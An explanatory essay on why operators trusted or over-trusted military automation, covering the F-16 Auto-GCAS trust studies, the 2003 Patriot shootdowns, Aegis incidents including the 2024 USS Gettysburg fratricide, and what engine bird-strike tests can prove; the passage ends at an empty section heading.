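Time works better than height as the trigger for a recovery because an aircraft loses height faster in a steeper dive. At 500 knots, an aircraft covers about 386 metres in 1.5 seconds, losing about 193 metres of height in a 30° dive but only about 34 metres in a 5° dive. A height limit that left enough room in the steep dive would cause many needless recoveries in shallow, low-level flight.

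The nuisance budget also limited how much error the engineers could allow for. The software predicts the aircraft's path from its position and speed, compares it with the terrain map, and begins a recovery when the two are about to meet. It has to start a little early in case the map, the position or the predicted recovery is slightly wrong. Together, those allowances had to fit into 1.5 seconds. If they had needed two seconds, the system would either have irritated pilots or sometimes acted too late.

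The recovery is abrupt. The aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. A gentler climb would have to begin sooner, so the hard pull is one reason the system can wait before taking over. Pilots train to fly the same manoeuvre themselves.

The test pilots who set the limits for when a recovery becomes annoying were alert and knew they were approaching the ground, unlike the pilots the system is meant to rescue. Using alert pilots was appropriate because only a conscious pilot can find a recovery annoying. However, the tests could not show whether the same limits would suit pilots in ordinary squadrons.

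### What test pilots and engineers thought

From 2012 to 2014, Nhut Ho, an engineer at California State University, Northridge, led a study of people who had worked on Auto-GCAS. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, and Koltai and colleagues both report on the study's 15 experimental test pilots. All had flown with the system, and they had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. The pilots filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews of 20 minutes to an hour. The researchers looked for recurring themes in the answers.

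Lyons and colleagues say the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Pilots told interviewers that the system did not pull up sooner than they would have themselves. They had also seen it work in testing and recognised the manoeuvre. Koltai and colleagues found that pilots' good opinion of the development team had raised their trust before they flew with the system. Pilots were more willing to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when a manager or an engineer did.

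The cockpit cue was more controversial. As a collision approaches, two chevrons appear on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. They move in from the left and right and meet when the automatic recovery begins. Pilots said the chevrons helped them anticipate the system and gave them a chance to recover first. But some worried that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Developmental test pilots typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots wanted them on.

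Nearly two-thirds of the pilots who rated levels of automation said they would be comfortable with level 7 on a ten-level scale, where the system does the whole job and then tells the pilot what it did. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS gave the lowest ratings. Experience may have made the others more accepting, or the pilots who liked the system may have stayed with the programme longer.

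Eleven pilots also plotted their initial and current trust against the system's capability. Their initial trust tended to fall well below the line where trust equals capability, and their current trust slightly below it. Koltai and colleagues take this as a sign that the pilots' trust became better calibrated while they kept a healthy scepticism. But the pilots judged both their trust and the system's capability themselves. A pilot who overestimated the system could easily have placed himself near the line too, so the graph shows only that the pilots thought their trust was about right.

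Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them. Thirteen were flight test engineers, who felt responsible for the test pilots' lives and described withholding their trust until they had data. Four-fifths of the engineers chose level 7 for themselves. When they guessed what the pilots would choose, level 7 was again the most common answer, at 46%. The researchers argue that the engineers understood what pilots wanted, and that this helped them design something pilots would accept. The project included managers as a third group, but the researchers left them to later papers.

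### What happened in the squadrons

Test pilots and engineers had spent years with Auto-GCAS, and some had helped to shape it, but the pilots who received it in 2014 had done neither. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes AFRL's plan for a four-year field study of these pilots at bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea.

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year. The researchers held semi-structured interviews with F-16 pilots about how their opinions had formed, how well they understood the system and what stories they had heard. They concluded that pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately. That trust reflected the system's reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, and was tempered by healthy scepticism. The researchers were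 surprised that pilots reported no harm to reputation from activations, and that the cockpit cue appeared capable of changing how pilots flew on operations, as some test pilots had feared.

Pilots also tended to blame hardware for the system's faults, which let them keep trusting the design after one aircraft misbehaved. As with the drones described earlier, this makes sense only if the other aircraft don't share the fault. Thuloweit mentions in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that testers were still trying out fixes in 2016 for problems found in the field.

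*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) used survey answers from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots to test a common model of technology acceptance, in which people use a technology if they think it is useful, and are more likely to think so if it is easy to use. The pilots' belief that Auto-GCAS was useful was strongly related to their use of it. Ease of use was only moderately related to perceived usefulness, perhaps because Auto-GCAS runs in the background and requires almost no action from the pilot. The survey covers far more people than the interviews with test pilots, but it cannot establish that perceived usefulness causes use, because pilots who keep a system on for other reasons may come to regard it as useful.

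### Stories of saves

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country, call sign Ocho, passed out in a turn of more than 8 g over the American Southwest. His F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, repeatedly radioed him to recover. Auto-GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up. Ocho woke, saw the ground and pulled up too. O'Sullivan did not know at first whether the student or the software had saved the aircraft, and they worked it out from the head-up display recording.

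This is better evidence than most stories about machines. Ocho was unconscious as the aircraft dived, the recording shows what the software did, and the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without it. The story also shows other pilots that the system can work in an emergency, which most of them would not learn from many hours of uneventful flying because they will never need it.

Even so, a list of saves has no denominators, the same defect Mapes found in the old accident study. It does not show how often the system pulled up without good reason or failed to act when it should have. False stories can also spread. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had used a different system.

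AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count, from when the most recent confirmed save was in July 2020, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Lockheed Martin gives a higher total of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force had predicted that Auto-GCAS would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, so all three counts already exceed the forecast for lives.

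Saves are harder to count for the F-22, which has a different version of the system. Its pilot sets a minimum altitude, and the software treats that as an artificial floor, wherever the real ground is. An aircraft that breaks through this floor may still have time to recover, so it is less clear that the pilot would have died without the system. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science there had been three F-22 saves, including one in which the pilot responded to an alert. Lockheed Martin recognised only one save, in Alaska in 2020.

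### How well does this explain pilots' acceptance?

The usual explanation is that pilots accepted Auto-GCAS because it hardly ever interfered, made a manoeuvre they knew and visibly saved lives. Each part is plausible and agrees with laboratory research on trust. However, these features all arrived together, and none of the studies varied one while holding the others constant, so nobody can tell from them whether pilots would have accepted the system without the chevrons, for example, or before the first save. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment in which only some pilots would see the chevrons, to test whether those pilots flew lower.

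Pilots could switch Auto-GCAS off, so their acceptance means more than it would if they'd had no choice. But because leaving it on took no effort, their acceptance may show tolerance more than trust. Records of when and why pilots switched it off would be better evidence than their questionnaire answers. Koltai and colleagues noticed a possible reason for switching it off. Nearly every test pilot mentioned a colleague who had died in this kind of crash, yet several said Auto-GCAS would benefit other pilots and did not mention themselves.

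A more serious worry is that the system could make pilots bolder. Three of the 15 test pilots said it would change how pilots fly, and one reported flying lower more comfortably because of it. The designers expected it to prevent up to 98% of the crashes seen in the past. If it did, pilots would have to get into that kind of danger 50 times as often before the number of crashes returned to its old level. That margin applies only if the new dangers resemble the old ones. Pilots in past accidents had no reason to expect a rescue. Someone who flies low on purpose may meet obstacles or make manoeuvres that were rare in those accidents, and the system may handle them less well. The record of Auto-GCAS therefore seems to justify trusting it enough to leave it on, but not enough to fly lower.

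The researchers who studied this trust also had close ties to the programme. Lyons worked at AFRL, which had helped develop the system, and his co-authors included staff from NASA and the Air Force's flight test organisation. The Air Force's research office funded the first study. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that interviewing people involved in development may have made the results too positive. The later field study largely avoids that problem through its choice of pilots, but AFRL ran it too. Lachance reports that researchers working to improve trust in such systems hoped to see more news stories about saves. Researchers who want pilots to trust a machine more may be slower to notice when pilots trust it too much.

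Other forces have since chosen the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to two types of jet. Taiwan plans to equip all its F-16Vs before the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Taiwanese lawmakers had pressed for it after a pilot disappeared off the coast in January 2026, although the air force said a computer failure might have caused the crash. These decisions show that governments value the system, but they do not show whether pilots trust it.

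### What would not carry over to a wider task

Auto-GCAS has an unusually simple task because a pilot almost never wants to hit the ground. The system does not need to work out what the pilot is trying to achieve. A pilot would often have a good reason to disagree with a machine that chose routes or targets, or with an autonomous wingman (an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed one).

The ground also stays where the map shows it, and engineers can use the laws of motion to predict fairly well where a jet will be a few seconds later. They can therefore calculate the last moment for a recovery and ask pilots how close to that moment they are willing to go. For most decisions, no one can calculate a last moment to act. If a machine advises a pilot to break off an attack, for example, the right time depends on the enemy, the mission and how much risk the commander will accept, and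 experienced pilots may disagree about it. Engineers could still ask users when they would find an intervention annoying, but they might get a wide range of answers instead of a single figure like 1.5 seconds.

The short takeover also matters, because Auto-GCAS makes one manoeuvre that pilots already know and then gives the aircraft back. A system that kept control for several minutes could do many different things, most of which a pilot would have had little chance to practise or even see. The pilot might also lose track of the situation and struggle to take over again.

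Finally, the ranking of the three rules depends on a human normally flying the aircraft. The designers could let the system stay inactive in doubtful cases because the pilot could handle them. A machine that flies the whole mission cannot leave doubtful cases to someone else, so its designers could not earn pilots' trust by having it intervene less.

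## Why did Patriot crews rely on a system whose weaknesses were known?

Auto-GCAS takes the controls only when a crash is seconds away, and it leaves doubtful cases to the pilot. By contrast, the US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, has an automatic mode that fires at whatever its software has classified as a threat unless a soldier stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aviators.

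Some people had known about the weaknesses behind these deaths for years. Army testers had found one of them, pilots were nervous about flying near Patriot radars, and an Army psychologist had warned about how crews would use the system. But little of this had reached the crews' training, and the Army had encouraged them to trust the system.

### Two modes and an inherited logic

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. The radar detects an object, and the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew then has to add information from other sources, such as where friendly aircraft are flying. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system launches only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it launches unless an operator halts it. If the crew is confused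 or slow, the system will therefore hold fire in semi-automatic mode but launch in automatic mode.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He once asked an engineer at a main contractor where the rules for automatic mode had come from. The engineer said they came from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

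Safeguard was meant to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. Wasting an interceptor would have mattered far less than missing a warhead, so it made sense to let the computer do nearly everything once someone had approved the start. Patriot operates lower down, where friendly jets, drones and enemy missiles may share the air, and its software can easily misidentify them. Hawley judged the software's rules too brittle for this traffic. He also objected that automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which crews could influence an engagement.

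When the Army introduced Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software because Safeguard had already supplied it, and because a mostly automatic defence might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

### Confidence after the Gulf War

The Army's attitude changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. The missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode. Analysts have disputed how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but the Army was very pleased with it after the war. Hawley heard stories of close calls with friendly aircraft, none of which had ended in a shootdown.

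In Patriot's worst failure of the 1991 Gulf War, it did not fire at a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Jeffrey Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing* that the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they did not hurry to install it because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on for that long. Soldiers can die when Patriot fails to fire as well as when it fires wrongly, so a commander could not keep everyone safe just by telling crews to distrust it.

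In 1992 Hawley was working at Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air-defence school. He read the existing research on people and automation and concluded that the Army would get into trouble if it kept using automatic mode as it had in the Gulf. He told the people who developed the system and its training, and wrote a working paper, but to no effect. The Army went on to staff Patriot with less experienced crews and train them for less time, which left them less able to check the machine even as the Army asked them to depend on it more.

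People easily give too much credit to a warning that came true, because most organisations receive many that do not. Hawley concedes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors people will make, but not when they will make them or how many. One of the officers who investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything. However, the Army Research Laboratory did not publish a version until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check how specific the original was.

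### The Tornado

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The first arrived safely. A Patriot battery guarding the base classified the second as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and shot it down. Both crew members died.

An anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the battery itself, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry, which Ding cites. If the software was right, waiting would have risked their lives. But Shukla (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area. British investigators thought a deliberate pause might have given the system time to correct its classification, or the crew time to check it by other means.

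The crew also lacked two kinds of information that might have made them pause. Military aircraft carry Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which answers coded radio queries to show that the aircraft is friendly. American investigators concluded that the Tornado's IFF was probably not working. The battery was short of communications equipment, so its crew did not have a full picture of what was flying nearby.

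If the enemy fires no anti-radiation missiles, every one that the Patriot's software reports is a false alarm, however accurate the software is overall. A crew can allow for this only if it knows that the enemy is unlikely to fire such missiles and that the software sometimes reports them by mistake. Army testers had already found this problem, but Ding, quoting the defence analyst Paul Scharre, says that the Army neither corrected it nor included it in operators' training.

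### The F-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery but hurt no one.

Patriot commanders also wanted a "second look" before the system fired, so their units left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could still choose a target, but no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

About a week later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was coordinating several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending them to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found the F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

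Because standby was the only thing keeping the system from firing, the ordinary order to make the launchers "ready" had become, in effect, an order to fire. According to Hawley, the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it in the rush. An Army board wanted to reprimand the director for not stopping the missile in flight, which Hawley considered hindsight.

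Accounts of the software's mistake differ. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile. In his later account, he described only a false track, with the jet in the wrong place at the wrong time. Ding explains that such "ghost tracks" could appear when Patriot radars near each other tracked the same aircraft. If that happened here, the F-18 may have helped create the false target, which would make it less of a coincidence that the interceptor hit the jet.

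### Rote drills and blind faith

Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory in 2004 to find out why crews had shown what he called an "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley's team read documents, interviewed people and watched Patriot crews train and operate. It found automation bias, but also that the crews had done what the Army had taught them.

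Much of Patriot crews' training consisted of rote drills in set procedures, and the Army judged crews ready for duty when they could carry these out correctly. A Patriot platoon leader whom Shukla quotes complained that unrealistic practice battles, with too much going on at once, taught crews to "just react". Such drills can help a crew respond faster to a missile, but they give it little practice in questioning whether a reported missile is real.

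Hawley argues that rote training makes operators brittle in the same way as the software. If so, a human check adds very little, because a crew that has learned to respond to the label on the screen will tend to make a mistake whenever the label is wrong. The earlier example of the operator who switched between machine and manual control showed that people improve on a brittle machine only if they recognise the unusual cases.

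The Army also discouraged doubt. Before the war, Hawley writes, its position was that crews should trust Patriot without question. The Army's own board later criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" among the system's developers and users.

Patriot's results in the campaign show how such general trust can mislead. US units made 11 engagements, according to Armed Forces Journal. In nine they intercepted ballistic missiles, and in the other two they shot down friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the F-18. The nine interceptions were good evidence that Patriot could hit ballistic missiles, but not that it could recognise a friendly aircraft.

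The team's explanation fits these events well, but it rests on two shootdowns and on research that began after their outcomes were known. Nobody had tested differently trained crews in the same situation.

### What Patriot units lacked

A "high-reliability organisation" runs dangerous technology in unpredictable conditions and still has few serious accidents. Hawley takes his account of these organisations from Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whose examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their people stay wary even when all is going well, and treat small errors as possible signs of a large one. They also defer to whoever knows most about a problem, and can move authority up or down the hierarchy as the situation requires.

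Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units had not qualified in 2003 and still did not. The Army had told crews to trust the system, which is nearly the opposite of wariness, and had not changed course after near misses in 1991 and similar incidents in later tests. Few soldiers gained enough expertise for others to defer to them, because becoming even competent at such a job takes several years of full-time work, and the Army routinely reassigned people before then.

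The label "highly reliable" is circular if researchers give it to an organisation for having few accidents and then use it to explain why accidents are few. Hawley largely avoids this problem by pointing to specific practices that could be measured before an accident, such as how long soldiers stay in a post. Ding's reservation is that many of the model organisations worked outside combat, where managers could protect safety from competing goals. Patriot crews may come under attack, and being careful then can get them killed.

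### Did the trouble start with the crews or the software?

Ding thinks explanations that focus on crews and their units start too late, because developers make most of the important safety decisions before any crew sees the system. He blames the way the US military buys software. Under the "waterfall" model, officials first write the requirements, then a contractor designs and builds the system, and its intended users try it only near the end.

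Ding describes three harmful results. Controls can be confusing because no user tried them early. Developers may not find out how crews will really use the system, as with the computer that ran too long at Dhahran. Some faults remain even after users report them, because by then a redesign would cost too much. Hawley told him that an insect could change the settings on an early Patriot control panel by landing on it, and that the Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

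Ding's best evidence on the 2003 shootdowns is a 2005 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The task force reported that Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed poorly and that training exercises had already revealed the problem. It could not understand why nobody had found the money and determination to fix it.

Ding and Hawley largely agree, and both criticise the waterfall model. But much of Ding's evidence about Patriot comes from Hawley, so it does not independently support Hawley's account. They differ mainly in emphasis. Hawley suspects that the technology may be the easiest part to fix, and he wants more experienced, better-trained crews. Ding doubts that even experienced crews would have done much better in 2003, because they would still have had very little time and poor information. The British view that a pause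 could have saved the Tornado weakens Ding's argument.

The known facts fit both accounts. Developers had not fixed Patriot's tendency to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and instructors had not taught crews about it. In the F-18 case, Patriot units improvised the standby arrangement themselves, years after the design was complete, but they did so because the design gave them no good way to keep automatic mode and still approve each shot.

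Ding's cases do not settle whether the waterfall method made military software less safe. He examines three accidents involving waterfall software and one success with software that developers revised continually with its users. Since the waterfall model was the military's normal method, most accidents would involve waterfall software even if the method made no difference to safety. The success was a tool for scheduling flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Although its engineers repaired it within 12 hours during the operation, with users' help, it did not have to distinguish friendly jets from missiles, as Patriot did.

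A simulator experiment could separate the two explanations better. Researchers could replay the 2003 tracks, mixed with real attacks, to four groups of crews. Two groups would have ordinary training and two would have much longer training built around difficult cases. In each pair, one group would use the original software and the other would use a version that developers had revised with operators from the start. If the expert crews held fire on the Tornado while using the original software, and still hit the real missiles, Hawley's emphasis on training would be right. Ding's emphasis on software development would be right if the expert crews did no better than ordinary crews until the software changed. The two improvements might also work only together, and then it would make little sense to ask which mattered more.

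### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, first responded to the F-18 shootdown by barring crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. In Hawley's view, the order effectively took Patriot out of the war and did no harm only because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. The Air Force still held this authority when he wrote in 2017.

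The Army's later changes were more careful. It replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe, which, when on, requires the operator to consent to each engagement. It also added more oversight to the chain of people and equipment involved in a decision to fire. Trainees began to practise with incidents like those of 2003 and to learn how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong.

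The Army did much less to build expertise. It made training only slightly longer and mostly added the new material to an old curriculum. Hawley's team demonstrated a course based on repeated practice with expert instructors, and got good results. Units could then buy the training equipment, but according to Armed Forces Journal, few people followed up on the new way of teaching, and personnel rules kept moving soldiers out of their jobs. The Pentagon's head of operational testing wrote that Patriot by then demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, crews in tests were still having incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

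Weapon Safe cannot make up for this by itself. A person who approves every recommendation on the screen adds only a short delay. Hawley goes further and says that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### The Navy's experience with Aegis

The Navy's comparable system, Aegis, coordinates the radar and weapons of its cruisers and many of its destroyers. Aegis can automate everything from tracking a target to firing at it. But in the two best-documented shootdowns, the ships' officers made the mistaken decision to fire.

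In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Official investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Their error differed from that of the Patriot crews, who relied on bad information.

The Navy's investigators mainly blamed human error under stress. Ding points to the display, which showed an aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at the company that developed Aegis, had fought in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this rate. He had served on ships with earlier versions of the system and knew that operators would have to work it out themselves in combat. The indicator might have helped,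 although the crew had about four minutes to notice the climb without it.

A naval chain of command can have the same default as Patriot's automatic mode. In the carrier group that Shukla describes, the admiral used "command by negation", under which subordinate commanders act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. This lets a ship respond quickly, but it also means that if a subordinate decides to fire, the ship fires even when the superior is too confused or slow to assess the decision.

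### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets as they came in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew ejected, and the second passed within one or two aircraft lengths of the other jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier's strike group that night. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blamed a lack of joint training and cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not speak up firmly enough to prevent a mistake.

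Two systems that should have identified the jets, IFF and Link 16, had been failing. Shukla reports that the ship's log recorded an average of 11 IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown. The crew reset IFF five times in the last five hours without reporting the failures, although the carrier group's orders required every ship to have working IFF. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been getting worse for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening, according to Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead had a fault.

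The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction it then describes.

Some of the cruiser's crew knew that IFF was unreliable, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new team, unaware of the malfunction, had taken over in the combat centre as the jets were returning. Observers on board also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

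What an "unknown" contact indicates depends on whether IFF is working. If 90 of 100 contacts are friendly and 10 are hostile, a working IFF system that misses 1% of friendly aircraft will leave about 11 contacts without a friendly reply, and 10 of those will be hostile. If IFF is down, all 100 will lack one, and 90 of them will be friendly. An operator who doesn't know about the fault sees the same missing reply in both cases and may take it as strong evidence of an attack when it is no evidence at all.

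The cruiser's crew had practised little with the carrier group it was defending. It had operated with the group on seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a group exercise from ten days to two. On the night of the shootdown, the crew did not understand the timing of the air strikes or the plan for the jets' return, and had only a few printed slides from the briefing.

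Investigators nevertheless concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticised people at several levels for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. This may be fair, but the clues that mattered are always easier to pick out after an accident, as Hawley observed about the board in 2003. The cruiser could also continue the engagement unless someone ordered it to stop, and the officer on watch for the carrier group let almost five minutes pass after the first report without giving that order.

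The Truman lost two more jets before the deployment ended. One rolled out of its hangar during a sharp turn, and the other went into the sea after a badly maintained arresting wire failed. Carrier decks are a standard example of high reliability, so these losses suggest that an organisation can lose that reliability when it is short of people and under attack.

The Navy has since found that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships generally, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Because the Navy is changing software and training together, even a long period without another shootdown would not show whether Hawley or Ding had the better explanation.

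## What can a test prove to the people who will depend on the machine?

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Army testers found that the Patriot missile system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody taught the crews about the problem. Tests often supply most of the evidence about a new machine before people have to depend on it. Sociologists have studied how people decide whether to believe a test, and statisticians can calculate how much a series of trials proves, even when every trial succeeds.

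### Whether the test resembles real use

The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued in 1993 that people can learn about a machine from a test only if they accept that the test resembles real use. Engineers run a jet engine on a stand to predict how it will behave on a wing, and the prediction holds only if the two settings are alike in the ways that matter. Someone can therefore reject the result by arguing that the test conditions were different from real use, without disputing any measurement.

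Donald MacKenzie describes a dispute over what missile tests could prove in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California towards the Marshall Islands in the Pacific. In a war they would have flown north over the Arctic, a route that nobody could try in peacetime. Both sides accepted where the test missiles had landed, but critics argued that variations in the Earth's gravity might push the missiles off course on a path they had never flown. Defenders replied that engineers could measure these variations and allow for them.

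Harry Collins identified a further problem when he studied physicists looking for gravitational waves in the 1970s. Joseph Weber claimed that his detector had found them, but others built detectors and found nothing. To know whose detector worked, the physicists had to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, which was what they had built the detectors to find out. Collins used the term "experimenter's regress" for this circularity, in which people judge a result by the quality of the test and judge the test by whether it gave the right result.

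The philosopher Allan Franklin objected that physicists can escape the regress by calibrating an instrument on something they already understand. Military testers do the same when they hide known objects in a field and count how many a detector finds. The regress is hardest to escape when nobody has an independent answer, as when radiologists disagree about the diagnoses that researchers use to score an AI system.

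### Why committed users can be the most certain

MacKenzie also compared how certain different people were about missile accuracy. The people who produced the evidence knew its weaknesses, and opponents of the missiles doubted it for their own reasons. The most certain people were committed to the programme but had not helped produce the evidence. MacKenzie used interviews to sketch this pattern as a curve of uncertainty with a dip in the middle, which he called the certainty trough. He did not measure anyone's certainty.

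A military crew can easily end up in the trough because it belongs to the organisation that bought the machine and usually hears a summary of the tests without the arguments that went into them. This fits the Patriot crews of 2003. It fits Auto-GCAS less well, since squadron pilots who had not helped develop the system remained somewhat sceptical. One possible reason is that operators gather their own evidence once they start using a machine.

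### What happens when engineers fire birds into an engine

In *Epistemological Chicken*, John Downer (2009), another sociologist, describes a test that seems hard to dispute. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, requires manufacturers to show that a new jet engine can swallow birds. In 1960 an airliner hit a flock of starlings after taking off from Boston and crashed, killing 62 people. In January 2009 Canada geese disabled the engines of US Airways Flight 1549, but its pilots landed it on the Hudson River and everyone survived.

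The engineers mount the engine on an outdoor stand and run it up to its maximum climbing speed. They use a compressed-air cannon to fire in a dead bird weighing four pounds, or eight pounds for very large engines. They also fire in eight birds of one and a half pounds in quick succession, and sixteen of three ounces. The engine fails if it disintegrates, catches fire, throws blade fragments through its housing or cannot be shut down afterwards. In the tests with smaller birds, it must also keep running for five minutes and lose no more than a quarter of its output.

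The FAA has to use judgement to decide whether an engine has passed a bird-strike test. If two birds hit the same fan blade and the engine fails, the FAA may call the event "unrepresentative" and allow a retest. An engine that survives may have to repeat the test if the birds missed the designated points. Each decision may be reasonable, but two birds could also hit one blade in flight. A regulator that retests after unlucky failures but accepts lucky passes will overestimate the engine's ability to withstand bird strikes.

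Critics also dispute whether the test resembles a real bird strike. The FAA specifies the bird's weight but not its species, and engineers often use chickens, which are cheap but rarely hit jet engines in service. Birds of the same weight differ in shape and density, which affects how much of the bird each blade has to cut through. After an American Airlines aircraft ingested a cormorant in 2004, the airline blamed the extensive damage partly on the bird being meatier and bonier than others.

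Firing sixteen small birds one after another also may not have the same effect as a flock arriving at once, and real flocks can be much larger. One aircraft left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. Downer adds that the tests never use large birds in groups, although geese fly in flocks, but Discover describes a test in which General Electric fired four thawed geese together into an engine for the Boeing 787.

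The argument about speed has gone furthest. Engineers fire the birds at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner taking off or landing. Critics point out that aircraft may fly at 250 knots below 10,000 feet, and that a bird of the same weight carries about 56% more energy at that speed. The FAA replies that the faster test would be easier to pass, because 200 knots is more likely to put the greatest stress on the critical part of the blade. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, calls this an unproven assumption. Downer followed the argument further and concluded that both sides ended up relying on assumptions that nobody had tested or could test.

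A manufacturer could fire birds at both speeds into several identical engines and compare the damage, but the result might not apply to an engine with differently shaped blades. Critics also question the birds' species, number, spacing and weight classes, whether birds should hit the housing, whether to fit an automatic recovery system, and whether a carefully prepared engine can stand in for a worn one. With only two options for each of these eight choices, including speed, there are 256 combinations to try, and each could destroy an engine.

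A test can also become less realistic even if the engine and the procedure stay the same. AIN's *Bird-ingestion Test Requirements Amended* (2007) reports that the rule the FAA adopted in 2000 soon looked insufficient. The FAA tightened it in 2007 for engines with large inlets because bird patterns near airports had changed.

Downer concludes that a gap always remains between a test and the world, not that flying is dangerous. Engines routinely take in birds with hardly any effect, and airliners have a very good safety record. His conclusion is true, but it gives an operator little help in deciding how much to trust a particular test, since the gap may be large or small. The bird test screens out engines that can't survive one chicken, but it is much weaker evidence about a flock of geese, like the one that disabled Flight 1549's engines.

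Regulators cannot close this gap themselves, so they partly judge the people who build the machine. Downer (2009) notes in *Watching the watchmaker* that the FAA delegates much of its evaluation of new aircraft to the manufacturers. Similarly, the Auto-GCAS test pilots' opinion of the development team raised their trust in the system before they had flown with it.

### What a clean record proves

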